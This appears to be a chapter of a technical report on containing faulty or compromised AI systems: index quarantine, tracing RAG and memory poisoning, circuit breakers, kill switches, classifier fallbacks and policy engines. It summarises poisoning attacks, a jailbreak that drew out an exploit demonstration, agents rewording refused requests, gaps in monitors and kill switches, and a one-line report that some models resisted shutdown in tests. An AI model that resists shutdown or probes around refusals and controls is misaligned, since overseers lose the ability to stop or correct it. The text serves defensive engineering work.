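Operators can quarantine one document, everything from one source, a partition or a whole index. A narrow quarantine keeps more good documents available but works only if the operator knows where the bad text is.

Search systems normally split a document into passages and index each one, so withdrawing a document means hiding all its passages. Withdrawing a source requires every passage to have a label recording where it came from. A partition is a section of the index stored separately, such as one language or one client's files. Quarantining a partition makes sense when bad text arrived by one route but nobody can yet tell which documents carried it. If nobody knows how far the contamination has spread, operators have to withdraw the whole index.

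The usual way to hide a passage without deleting it is to mark it as withdrawn, which works only if the search excludes marked passages. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) examined this in software that stores memories for AI agents. They loaded each system with an outdated company policy, marked as revoked, and the policy that replaced it. One outdated policy required the agent to roll back production immediately after any failure. Two setups, Graphiti by default and mem0 after the researchers switched off its filter, returned the revoked text with its mark. Both ranked the revoked policy above its replacement, and agents acted on the revoked policy in 43.1% of 1,620 trials across nine models.

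When the search excluded marked records, the figure fell to zero. Telling the model to disregard superseded facts only reduced it to 37.2%, because the model received the text without the mark that showed which policy was out of date. Shen and colleagues studied old policies, not planted text, but a quarantine flag depends on the same filter. They also built a program to withhold outdated records. An early version inferred which of two conflicting policies was newer from their order in the search results. With a system that gave no dates, it hid the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised unsafe actions from 0% to 100%.

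To replace a whole index, operators can use an alias, a fixed name that points to whichever index is in use. A chatbot might search "support-docs", which points to the index built on 14 June. If that index is contaminated, the operator points the alias to a snapshot from 13 June, and new searches go there without any change to the chatbot. Searches already under way finish on the contaminated index.

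The snapshot must have been built with the same embedding model that the search now uses. The operator also has to pause the program that adds new documents, or that program will copy the bad ones into the restored index, much as Cloudflare's generator would have overwritten the good feature file. Restoring a snapshot also brings back anything staff deleted after it was made, such as a withdrawn price list or a customer's personal data, so somebody has to repeat those deletions.

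The operator should keep the suspect index where the chatbot can't search it. Investigators need it to find the documents behind a bad answer and the other answers that relied on them. If the alarm was false, the operator can restore the index in one step by pointing the alias back to it.

### Tracing a bad answer to its documents

An attacker needs very few documents to contaminate an index. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, planted five texts for each target question in a collection of about 2.7 million. The search returned five texts at a time, so the planted texts could take up all five results. Nine kinds of attack succeeded between 69% and 99% of the time on that collection, with GPT-4o-mini writing the answers.

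Attacks succeed less often against some newer models. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested 15 attack scenarios on five models. The attacks succeeded in 7 scenarios against GPT-5.3, 9 against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 against Llama 4, though only one of Claude's answers broke safety rules. With so few scenarios, a difference of one or two between models means little.

Two research systems trace a wrong answer back to the texts that caused it. The earlier one, RAGForensics (*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, 2025), starts with a user's report of a question and a wrong answer, and repeats the search. A language model judges whether each of the five texts returned pushes towards the reported answer, true or not. The system sets aside the texts that do, searches again, and stops when it has found five that don't. In tests on three attacks and three collections, with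 50 reports for each combination, it classified between 97.4% and 99.6% of texts correctly.

RAGForensics did much worse when Zhang and colleagues tested it against attacks that make the chatbot refuse to answer. A text can provoke a refusal without resembling one, so the judging model often failed to flag it. Even after RAGForensics removed everything it flagged, four such attacks still succeeded between 55% and 97% of the time.

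Their own system, RAGOrigin, measures what each text does to the answer. It ranks the collection by similarity to the question and feeds the texts to the chatbot in groups of five, moving down the ranking until enough groups no longer produce the reported answer. It then gives each text in that range a score, which is the average of three measurements put on a common scale:

- how close the text is to the question in the search system;
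- how well a second language model can predict the question after reading the text;
- how well that model can predict the wrong answer after reading the text and the question.

Finally, it sorts the texts into two clusters and labels the one with the higher average score as poisoned. The main tests covered nine attacks on five collections, with 100 wrong answers for each combination of attack and collection. After the researchers removed the texts labeled as poisoned, no attack in these tests succeeded more than 1% of the time.

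In both studies, the researchers knew that planted text had caused every reported error. Language models also make mistakes without poisoning, and RAGOrigin always labels one of its two clusters as poisoned, so it would mislabel clean documents if run on an ordinary mistake. An operator therefore has to establish separately that poisoning took place. Software that quarantined documents after every complaint would also let anyone remove an accurate document by reporting a correct answer as wrong.

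A trace covers only the question somebody reported. If it leads to three false documents from one supplier, investigators still have to check everything else that supplier sent, including documents on subjects no customer has asked about yet.

### Copies outside the index

Many chatbots save answers to common questions in a cache so they don't have to search and write a new answer each time. After a document is quarantined, the cache may keep serving answers based on it. If each saved answer lists its source documents, software can delete only the affected answers. Otherwise the operator has to empty the whole cache and accept slower replies while it refills.

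Summaries are harder to find. If a program condenses 50 reports into a weekly digest and adds it to the index, a false claim from one report is now in a document with a different name and source, so a filter on the original source will miss it.

Agent memory can carry the text further still. *MemoryDojo* (2026) describes the memory after session t as

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

where τₜ is the record of the session, including every document the agent read, and U is the program that updates the memory. Before the next session, the agent searches Mₜ for anything relevant. If it reads a planted document once, the text can therefore come back in later sessions that never touch the index. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) points out that agents retrieve such entries without checking where they came from. In its tests on two agents, attacks on memory succeeded 50.46% of the time on average.

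In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) followed planted memories through to attempted removal. In one example, an agent reads a PDF with payment instructions valid until 30 June, saves them without the date, and sends a payment to an obsolete account on 13 July. They ran 310 such cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. The planted content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases and led to the harmful action in 50.3%.

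They then asked the agents to clean up their memories, without saying what was wrong. The agents removed or neutralised the bad memory in 86.3% of poisoned cases, but repaired the memory without losing anything useful in only 56.1%. Results varied widely with the surrounding software. With the same model (GPT-5.5) and memory system (A-MEM), the success rate was 93% in the agent program OpenClaw and 24% in another, Hermes. Smaller differences, unlike this one, are unreliable because each combination attempted each case only once and a language model that agreed with human reviewers about 91% of the time did most of the judging.

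*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) says the difficulty arises because bad memories are entangled with good ones, and proposes gradually weakening suspicious memories while reinforcing sound ones. Operators can also restore a copy of the memory from before the contamination, but the agent may then repeat a later payment because the restored memory has no record of it.

### Removing the source or restoring the index

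Suppose a company's index holds 100,000 documents, and 2,000 of them (2%) come from a supplier whose product data has gone bad. The chatbot gives 10,000 answers a day, and 3,000 of them (30%) use the supplier's documents. The operator should judge the urgency by the share of answers affected, which is 30%. This share can be much larger than the share of documents because searches more often return documents on the subjects that customers ask about most. An attacker can also write documents to rank highly. *MemoryGraft* (2025) found that a small number of poisoned records made up a large fraction of what an agent retrieved for relevant requests.

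The operator could remove the supplier's documents or restore yesterday's index. Suppose two-thirds of the 3,000 answers could rely on other documents, leaving 1,000 with no support. Suppose also that staff have updated 1,000 documents from other sources since yesterday, and that these appear in 400 answers a day.

| Action | If the data went bad overnight | If it went bad a week ago |
|---|---|---|
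| Remove the source | 1,000 answers without support | 1,000 answers without support |
| Restore yesterday's index | 400 answers from out-of-date text | 3,000 answers still exposed to bad data, and 400 from out-of-date text |
| Restore an index from before the fault | The same as restoring yesterday's | Up to 2,800 answers from out-of-date text |

The figure of 2,800 assumes that staff update a different 1,000 documents each day and that each day's updates have the same effect on answers. If the data went bad overnight, restoring the index is better as long as an out-of-date answer does less than 2.5 times the harm of an unanswered question (1,000 / 400). Harm will often be below that limit because most day-old text is still correct, though perhaps not for a company that changed its prices this morning. When nobody knows the date of the fault, removing the source is safer because it works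 however old the fault is.

If the documents are well labelled, the operator can combine the two methods by removing the supplier's current documents and restoring only that supplier's documents from the last good snapshot. Documents from other sources stay current, and the 1,000 answers have supporting documents again, although the supplier's data will be somewhat old.

Operators who want to keep the index in service can instead filter the passages after each search. *RAGuard* (2026) tested such a defence with 5% to 30% of the collection poisoned, but assumed that the collection still contained the correct document. If the supplier is the only source on its own products, filtering leaves the same gap as quarantine.

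The chatbot may not make that gap obvious. A similarity search returns the nearest passages even if they match poorly, so once the supplier's manual is gone, a question about its boiler may bring up the manual for another make. The model may answer from that manual, or from what it learned in training, and sound just as confident as before. The operator has to tell the model to abstain when the passages do not contain the answer, but the weak effect of prompts in the revoked-policy trials suggests that an instruction alone is not enough. Software can also send a fixed reply when no passage reaches a minimum similarity score, though a high minimum will block some questions that the chatbot could have answered.

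When the system abstains, people have to do the work. If all 1,000 daily customers contact staff instead and each conversation takes six minutes, the quarantine adds 100 hours of staff work a day.

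## How do circuit breakers and kill switches stop a running system?

Withdrawing a tool or a supplier's documents helps only if the operator knows which part is at fault. If the operator doesn't know yet, or the harm is growing quickly, it may be better to halt the whole operation. A circuit breaker can later resume the operation automatically, while a kill switch leaves it off until a person restarts it. Both can go wrong. In December 2025, Cloudflare's engineers used a kill switch to turn off an internal testing tool and triggered an outage for customers who account for about 28% of the company's web traffic.

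### Closed, open and half-open

A software circuit breaker sits between a program and a service it calls. Its states are named after those of an electrical breaker, so calls go through when it is closed and stop when it is open.

| State | What happens to a call | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | The breaker passes it on and records whether it succeeded | Too many recent calls have failed, and the breaker opens |
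| Open | The breaker rejects it at once, without contacting the service | A fixed wait runs out, and the breaker becomes half-open |
| Half-open | The breaker passes on a few test calls and rejects the rest | The test calls succeed and the breaker closes, or they fail and it opens again |

Suppose a company's chatbots make four calls a second to a service that looks up orders. The circuit breaker tracks the last 20 calls, opens when at least 50% of them have failed, waits 30 seconds and then allows three test calls. At noon the service, which had been handling every call successfully, goes down for five minutes. After 2.5 seconds, ten of the last 20 calls have failed and the breaker opens. At about 12:00:33 the three test calls fail, so the breaker waits another 30 seconds. The first nine rounds of test calls all fail. The tenth, at about 12:05:03, succeeds, and the breaker closes.

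The breaker cuts the chatbots' calls to the dead service from 1,200 to 37 (the first ten and 27 test calls) and lets them tell customers immediately that order lookups are unavailable. It also keeps repeated requests from arriving all at once when the service restarts. But customers may have to wait up to 30 seconds for lookups to resume after the service recovers, though in this case they wait less than three.

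The 2.5-second figure applies only if calls to a dead service fail at once. If each call hangs until a ten-second time limit, the breaker has no failures to count for the first ten seconds, and the chatbots will have sent about 50 calls by the time it opens. Cutting the time limit to two seconds would make the breaker open eight seconds sooner, while halving the failure threshold would save little more than one second.

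Partial faults are harder to handle. If 30% of calls fail, an average window of 20 contains six failures, below the threshold of ten. But by chance about 5% of windows contain ten or more, and at four calls a second a new window fills every five seconds, so the breaker will probably open within two minutes. If all three test calls must then succeed, the breaker closes after only 34% of rounds and keeps the service out of use for about a minute and a half on average. If it tolerates one failure in three, it closes after 78% of rounds, and the average falls to under 40 seconds.

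### Triggers for AI agents

A circuit breaker that counts failed calls will miss many of an AI agent's worst mistakes, because the calls that cause them succeed. Operators therefore need thresholds based on what the agent does. Stock exchanges similarly halt trading when prices fall too far, even though every trade has gone through correctly.

Spending is the easiest to measure. Suppose an agent usually spends $0.40 on a task and has a limit of $4. If it gets stuck in a loop that costs $1 a minute, the breaker stops it after four minutes. With no limit, it could spend $480 in eight hours. If agents can start other agents, the operator also needs a limit on total spending, because 200 agents could spend $800 without any of them exceeding its own limit.

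A circuit breaker can also stop an agent after a few of its requests have been refused. An agent that is refused should change its plan or ask the user. If it keeps rewording the request or trying other tools, it may be looking for a way around the rule. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, stops after repeated refusals.

A limit on the call rate catches runaway loops, such as an agent that normally issues one refund every five minutes but then issues ten in one minute. It won't catch an agent that deletes a database, because that takes a single call.

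Some faults only show up in the order of an agent's actions. An agent may have permission to read a customer list, compress a file and upload files to an outside address, but doing all three in a row looks like theft. A rule against that sequence is easy to write. To catch sequences that nobody anticipated, software has to compare the agent's actions with its past behaviour or have a second model read the record, and both methods raise more false alarms.

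The half-open state, in which the breaker lets a test call through after a wait, suits agents badly. A test refund costs money, whereas a failed order lookup does almost no harm. Waiting 30 seconds also doesn't change the agent's plan, and the text that misled it may still be in its conversation. The operator can let the agent resume with read-only tools or have a person approve its next few actions. After an unexplained burst of spending or deletions, it is safer to keep the breaker open until a person resets it.

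Researchers also use the name "circuit breakers" for a training method that works quite differently. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou and colleagues (2024) altered a model's internal representations, the patterns of numbers it computes while processing text. Their training redirects the patterns that lead to harmful output, so that the model breaks off or produces nonsense, and leaves the patterns for harmless text nearly unchanged. This changes the model's weights. The method keeps no record of recent calls, has no open state for an operator to reset, and can't stop a program that is already running.

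### Sending flagged requests to another model

An AI company can also stop a single request and leave the rest of the service running. Anthropic built this into its Claude Fable 5 model, released on 9 June 2026. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check what users ask and what the model writes. When a classifier flags a request, for example because it might help with a cyberattack, another model answers instead. At launch, that model was Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic described as its next most capable.

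The software can act on much weaker evidence than it would need to shut down the service, because a wrongly flagged user still gets an answer, though a somewhat worse one. Anthropic uses this leeway and deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Users who find a small gap in the classifiers then usually reach only material inside this "safety margin".

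Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes both correct and mistaken flags, so fewer than 5% of sessions contained a mistaken flag, but nearly all the flags could still have been mistaken. For example, if a classifier flags 40,000 out of a million sessions, including all 1,000 that are real attempts at misuse, then the other 39,000, or 97.5% of those flagged, are harmless.

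Individual users' experiences also differ widely from the average. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so a biology student would have met the fallback constantly, while someone editing novels might never have seen it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a new classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. To build it, Anthropic rewrote its rules for which biology questions are harmless and retrained the classifier on them. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to another model, by then Claude Opus 5.

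Anthropic claimed that the later Fable 5.1 had 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Part of that reduction came from newly allowing the model to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them. That part didn't require the classifier to get any better at telling good requests from bad. Percentage reductions like this also don't measure what share of the remaining flags are wrong.

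Users need to know when a fallback happens. Anthropic at first hid its safeguards on requests about developing advanced language models. In an explanation reprinted by Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, the company said that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because users can probe them, while it could target hidden ones more narrowly and release them sooner. Anthropic later called this "the wrong tradeoff" and made the fallback to Opus 4.8 visible. Hidden safeguards are especially troublesome for a business that has built a product on the model. If answers get worse without notice, its engineers may blame their own latest release and roll back something that was working.

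### Pausing an agent in the middle of a task

Checking requests one at a time doesn't help much when each one looks harmless. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model trained for long tasks. When a limited number of staff used it, they saw new kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had missed, and OpenAI paused access. The company then turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks.

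OpenAI built a monitor that reviews everything an agent has done in a session for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's restriction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user. OpenAI says the user can then examine what happened and choose what to do.

Suppose a user tells an agent not to touch the billing folder, and 300 steps later the agent edits a file there. The edit looks ordinary on its own, but a monitor that reads the whole record also sees the instruction. Rereading the whole record after every step takes a lot of compute, because over 300 steps the monitor processes 1 + 2 + … + 300 = 45,150 steps in total. Checking after every tenth step reduces this to 4,650, but the agent can then take up to nine more actions after a bad one before the monitor checks.

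A pause is easy to reverse because the agent keeps its place in the task. However, the agent's credentials still work during a pause, and a program it started earlier may keep running. A paused agent can also hold up other work. If it has locked a database table and pauses at midnight while the user is asleep, the table could stay locked until morning, so it makes sense to turn a pause into a full stop after a set time.

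### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic disabled it for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) attributes the shutdown to a US government export control order that cited national security. The order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for selected cybersecurity partners.

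Anthropic suspended both models for all users, including Americans, whom the order did not require it to cut off. It did so because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An operator can stop part of a service only if it can tell which users or requests belong to that part.

According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no details of its concern. The company later said that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration. It argued that if the government recalled models over such narrow findings,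 nearly all new releases by leading AI companies would stop. These accounts of the order and the tests come from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

Users kept access to Anthropic's other models, but Fable 5 did not pass their requests to another model the way it did after a flag, at least for programs that called it directly. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Willison (2026) reports running a script that sent Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute. The script worked until 9:59 pm Eastern time, more than four and a half hours after the order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm. It then received an error message that Fable 5 was unavailable and that he should use Opus 4.8. A program with Fable 5's name written into it would have kept failing until somebody changed the name.

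A business can prepare for this by choosing a second model and setting its software to switch to it if the first becomes unavailable. It should test its prompts and tools on the second model beforehand.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, so more requests fell back to Opus 4.8.

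Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of a shared standard for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easy it is to find. For the most severe class, Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it had confirmed the severity. If companies and governments accepted such a scale, they could agree in advance which scores justify a narrow block and which justify a suspension.

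### What a kill switch has to do

Anthropic could stop Fable 5 by refusing requests on servers that it or its cloud partners controlled. An agent that runs on a company's own computers is harder to stop, because it may have started other programs and logged in to other services. A complete kill switch needs six functions.

| Function | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Refuse new work | The next job in the queue goes to another copy of the agent |
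| End running processes | A script that the agent started keeps deleting files |
| Revoke credentials | Another copy, or a thief, uses the same access from elsewhere |
| Cut network access | Data keeps leaving the company while the other measures take effect |
| Block relaunch | Other software restarts the agent a few seconds later |
| Preserve evidence | Nobody can work out what the agent did and what needs repair |

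People often forget that a stopped system may restart automatically. Many servers run a supervisor program that restarts any process that stops, because it can't distinguish a deliberate stop from a crash. The operator has to set the supervisor to keep zero copies running before ending the processes, or it will replace them as fast as they are stopped.

The best order of steps depends on the harm. If an agent is sending data out of the company, the operator should cut the network first. That stops the leak and keeps the agent's working memory intact for investigators, whereas ending the process erases it. If the agent is deleting files on its own machine, the operator should freeze the process, copy its memory and then end it. When cutting the network, the operator needs to leave one administrative connection open, or someone will have to walk to the machine to carry out the remaining steps.

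In tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so a kill switch shouldn't rely on the agent's cooperation, and the agent shouldn't be able to change it.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber defence, published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions. The advice tells organisations to make sure they can halt autonomous activity immediately, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. That includes restricting an agent's network access and its communication with the servers that run its model. An agent can't choose its next action without a model. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that the agency described the ability to halt activity as being able to "pull the plug".

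Much of the NCSC's advice covers the preparation that makes such a stop possible. Each agent should have its own identity and only a few, short-lived credentials. The agency counts keys, OAuth grants and logged-in sessions as part of the blast radius, and the operator can use the same inventory as a list of what to revoke. The NCSC also wants logs that link each action to a specific system or user, and a named person responsible for the agent. It warns against relying only on safeguards built into the model, since an agent may find weaknesses in the controls around it. The advice is not law, and the agency plans to replace it with formal guidance. Legislators have proposed making kill switches compulsory for some AI systems.

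### CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch

On 3 November 2026 the American security company CrowdStrike began selling the AI Kill Switch. CrowdStrike claimed in its press release that a defender could stop an agent where it runs, block it from launching again on chosen machines and cut off its access to the company network. An authorised administrator must trigger the switch, and the product records every such action. If the product worked as claimed, it would cover most of the functions in the table.

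The version on sale that day did less. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports that it could block an agent's access to its AI models through a connected gateway. CrowdStrike was still developing controls for cloud services, identities, applications and browsers, and had given no release date for a feature to end an agent's processes on the machine where it runs. The press release says that termination comes "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint", meaning that machine. A CrowdStrike blog post (2026) describes the product more modestly, as control over model access and a foundation for wider containment.

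Blocking an agent's access to its model at the gateway is useful and matches part of the NCSC's advice, but it doesn't stop processes the agent has already started. If the agent has written and started a script that copies a database to an outside server, the block prevents it from writing another script, but the first keeps running with the credentials it already has. The block also has no effect on an agent that reaches its model by a route outside the gateway or runs a model on the same machine.

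Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, a security company with its own products to sell, told Cybernews in *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* that the hard part is knowing which agent to stop, stopping it in time and proving afterwards what it did. If an agent deletes 20 files a second and an administrator needs five minutes to find it and trigger the kill switch, it will delete 6,000 files before it stops.

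TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* mentions a rival product from Trust3 AI that stops an agent without an administrator when the agent's security score falls below a set threshold. It also lists switches from Straiker, which can suspend a single agent or revoke its access to particular tools, and from JetStream Security, which can disable one agent without disrupting the rest. These descriptions do not come from independent tests. An automatic switch saves the five minutes, but its reliability depends on the score that triggers it.

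### Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025

A kill switch triggered an outage at Cloudflare less than three weeks after the company's bot-detection file caused an earlier one. The second outage did not involve AI. The company was trying to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Cloudflare's firewall holds the content of each request in memory while checking it for attacks, and engineers were raising the limit on how much it holds from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte.

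Cloudflare released this change gradually and noticed during the rollout that an internal tool for testing firewall rules didn't support the new size (Cloudflare, 2025). Nobody needed the tool at that moment and it didn't affect customers' traffic, so Cloudflare turned it off.

To turn off a testing tool, Cloudflare's engineers used a kill switch designed to disable misbehaving firewall rules quickly. Each rule has an action, such as "block" or "log". The testing tool depended on a rule with the action "execute", which makes the firewall run another set of rules, in this case the ones under test. Cloudflare had used the kill switch in several earlier incidents, and the engineers followed the standard procedure, but nobody had ever applied it to an "execute" rule.

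The switch itself worked, and the firewall skipped the rule and the test rules below it. But a later step in the program was written as if every "execute" rule would have results to collect. The skipped rule had none, so the program failed, and visitors received an error instead of the page they had asked for. The bug had been in the code for years but had done no harm because nobody had switched off a rule of this type.

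| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:47 | The change begins to spread and errors start |
| 08:48 | The change has reached the whole network |
| 08:50 | Automated alerts go off and Cloudflare declares an incident |
| 09:11 | Engineers reverse the change |
| 09:12 | All traffic is back to normal |

Only customers who used both an older version of Cloudflare's traffic software and its standard set of firewall rules lost service. They accounted for about 28% of the HTTP traffic (requests for web pages and similar data) that Cloudflare serves. If traffic was steady, losing 28% of it for 25 minutes is equivalent to a complete outage of about seven minutes. The newer version of the software, written in a programming language that prevents this kind of mistake, ran without errors.

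Cloudflare wrote that it identified the problem shortly after the change, but 21 minutes passed between the alerts and the reversal. The reversal took about a minute to spread. Software that automatically undid the latest network-wide change when errors surged could have ended the outage at about 08:51, after four minutes.

Operators of AI agents can easily make the same mistake. Suppose an operator disables a tool that converts currencies, and the next step in the agent's program needs a number from it. That step may crash, or it may treat the missing number as zero and issue an invoice for zero. To find such faults in advance, the operator has to disable each type of component the switch can stop and watch the programs that depend on it.

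### What Cloudflare changed in 2026

Cloudflare already had a safer way to release software. New versions went first to its own employees and then to a growing share of customers, starting with those on the free plan, and the company could reverse a bad release automatically. Settings, including the kill switch, went through a separate system that reached the whole network within seconds. After the November outage, Cloudflare started to introduce gradual releases for settings too, but had not finished by 5 December.

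Cloudflare (2026) announced on 1 May that the work was complete. A new system called Snapstone bundles a settings change into a package, releases it in stages, monitors the effects and rolls it back automatically if something goes wrong. It can handle data files like the one behind the November outage and control flags like the one behind the December outage.

Cloudflare also changed what its software does with settings it can't read. The software now keeps the last version that worked, if there is one. Otherwise, it either lets traffic through with reduced functionality or refuses it, whichever Cloudflare judged less harmful for that service. New engineering rules require programs to check that the things they depend on are in the expected state, and AI tools review all code against these rules. Cloudflare says the rules would have stopped both faults before release, but that is a weak test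 because its engineers wrote them with those two faults in mind.

Cloudflare secures its own tools with its own products, so an outage could lock engineers out of the tools they needed to end it. The company also fixed this problem by building backup ways to get into 18 key services, and more than 200 people practised using the emergency procedures on 7 April 2026. Any kill switch is vulnerable to the same kind of lockout if the operator must log in through the system that has failed.

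Releasing changes in stages also makes an emergency stop slower. Suppose a stop command goes to 1% of servers for two minutes, then to 10% for three, then to the rest. The faulty component keeps running on at least 90% of the network for five minutes. That delay would have been harmless for a testing tool that nobody was using, but not for a component that is deleting customers' data. Cloudflare says that "in most cases" its internal changes no longer reach the network instantly, so some may still do so. If a kill switch is one of them, engineers can't rely on a canary to reveal a bug in it and have to find the bug in rehearsals.

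## How does policy-as-code limit what the machine may do?

Rollbacks, quarantines and kill switches can do damage if software uses them on the wrong target or at the wrong moment. Policy-as-code guards against this by having a policy engine check each proposed action before it runs. Amazon and Microsoft released policy engines for AI agents in 2026. Such an engine can check actions from a remediation agent or an ordinary repair script in the same way.

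### From proposal to decision

Suppose an alarm reports that a support chatbot is refunding customers twice, and the remediation software proposes to disable the refund tool. The proposal goes to an enforcement point, a program that stands between the software and the system it would change. The enforcement point collects the relevant facts and sends them to the policy engine, which returns a decision but does not act on the refund tool itself. The enforcement point then carries out the action or drops it.

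AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a service of this kind, which checks an agent's tool calls at the gateway that carries them. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains why the check is there. AWS treats the model as untrusted because an agent's plan may rest on a hallucination or on instructions planted by an attacker. An attacker can also persuade a model to ignore a rule in its prompt. Checks in each tool's code are more reliable, but auditors have to look for them across many programs.

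AgentCore's rules are written in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed. Cedar's documentation lists four inputs to a decision: who is acting (the principal), what they propose to do (the action), what the action would affect (the resource) and the circumstances (the context), such as the severity of an alarm. Each rule either permits or forbids something. Cedar allows a request only if at least one permission matches it and no prohibition does, so it denies any request that matches no rule. The order of the rules makes no difference.

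A prohibition overrides every permission, so an operator can stop an action in an emergency by adding one rule without changing the others. AWS's sample code has a rule that permits refunds under $500 and an "emergency shutdown" rule that forbids all refunds. If the rules would always refuse a tool, AgentCore also leaves it off the agent's tool list, so a single prohibition both hides the tool and blocks calls to it.

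Microsoft chose a different default for its policy engine. The draft specification, *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), allows any action that no rule covers, unless the operator changes the setting. The engine also sorts rules by priority and stops at the first match, so a high-priority permission overrides a lower-priority prohibition. It is one of seven packages presented in Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) and, by the company's own figures, responds within 0.1 milliseconds in 99% of cases.

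The defaults matter most when the available tools change. Suppose an operator forbids "delete_index" and a later release renames the tool "drop_index". Microsoft's default allows the call, while Cedar's refuses it. But Cedar also blocks a newly added repair until someone writes a permission for it, and the operator may discover the omission during an incident.

### A policy and three requests

A short policy for remediation software might look like this, in plain words instead of a policy language:

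```
ALLOW   disabling one tool   if the alarm is severe
ALLOW   restoring a model    if it was in service within the past 7 days
ASK     restoring a model    if it has been out of service for longer
REFUSE  deleting an index    always
REFUSE  any change           if the software has made 6 changes in the past hour
REFUSE  any change           if more than 10% of servers would be changing at once
```

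When rules conflict, REFUSE takes precedence over ASK, and ASK over ALLOW. The engine refuses any request that no rule covers. In this example, the remediation software makes three requests during one severe alarm.

| Request | Circumstances | Line that settles it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the refund tool | 2 changes in the past hour, no servers changing | Disabling one tool in a severe alarm | Allow |
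| Restore a model from a month ago | 3 changes in the past hour, 10% of servers at a time | Restoring a model that has been out of service for more than 7 days | Approval needed |
| Delete a retrieval index | 3 changes in the past hour, no servers changing | Deleting an index | Refuse |

The policy allows the machine to switch off the refund tool because an operator can easily reverse a mistake by switching it back on. A month-old model may no longer work with the current prompts and tools, so a person should check it before it is restored. Deleting an index destroys evidence and has no advantage over quarantining it, so the policy denies deletion however severe the alarm. If the alarm had been only moderate, no rule would have covered the refund tool, and the engine would have denied that request too.

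### Cedar and Open Policy Agent

Cedar returns allow or deny, along with a list of the rules that decided the matter and any errors. It has no way to return "ask". An operator can work around this by treating approval as one of the circumstances:

```
permit (
  principal == Service::"remediation-7f3a",
  action == Action::"restoreModel",
  resource
)
when { context.daysOutOfService <= 7 || context.approved };
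```

The two vertical bars mean "or". For the month-old model, the enforcement point first sends the request with "approved" set to false, and Cedar denies it. It then sends the request again with "approved" set to true, and Cedar allows it. Approval is therefore the only thing missing, and the software can request it. For the index, Cedar denies both requests, so there is no reason to contact an approver.

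Open Policy Agent, a widely used general-purpose engine, can return "approval needed" directly, because its decisions can be arbitrary structured data, according to Open Policy Agent's *Philosophy*. The reply could also include the team that may approve and the time at which the approval lapses. The calling software then has to handle every answer the policy might give. If the operator adds "approval needed" to a policy and an older program only checks whether the answer is "refuse", that program will go ahead without approval.

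Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, which Microsoft describes as a layer around engines such as Open Policy Agent, tries to standardise the answers a policy engine can give: allow, warn, deny and escalate. It also defines eight points in an agent's run at which the software can consult the engine, such as before a tool call and again before the result reaches the model. The operator chooses which points to use. Microsoft objects that neither Cedar nor Open Policy Agent defines when to consult the engine or which facts to collect. Those facts matter because a credential for the messaging service Slack may be safe for posting a meeting summary but becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. Even under the new specification, the engine can use only the information that the surrounding software passes to it. If that software doesn't record which documents the agent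 has read, the engine can't apply a rule about what the agent may do after reading a confidential one.

### Limits on number and share

Cedar evaluates ordinary rules against each request separately, so the enforcement point has to count past changes and supply the total. AWS has since built Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar to sequences of actions and lets the engine record events itself. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* lists rate limits, time windows and prerequisite steps among Dogwood's features. In an example from AWS's *Temporal policies*, an agent may sell shares only if a matching approval came within the previous hour.

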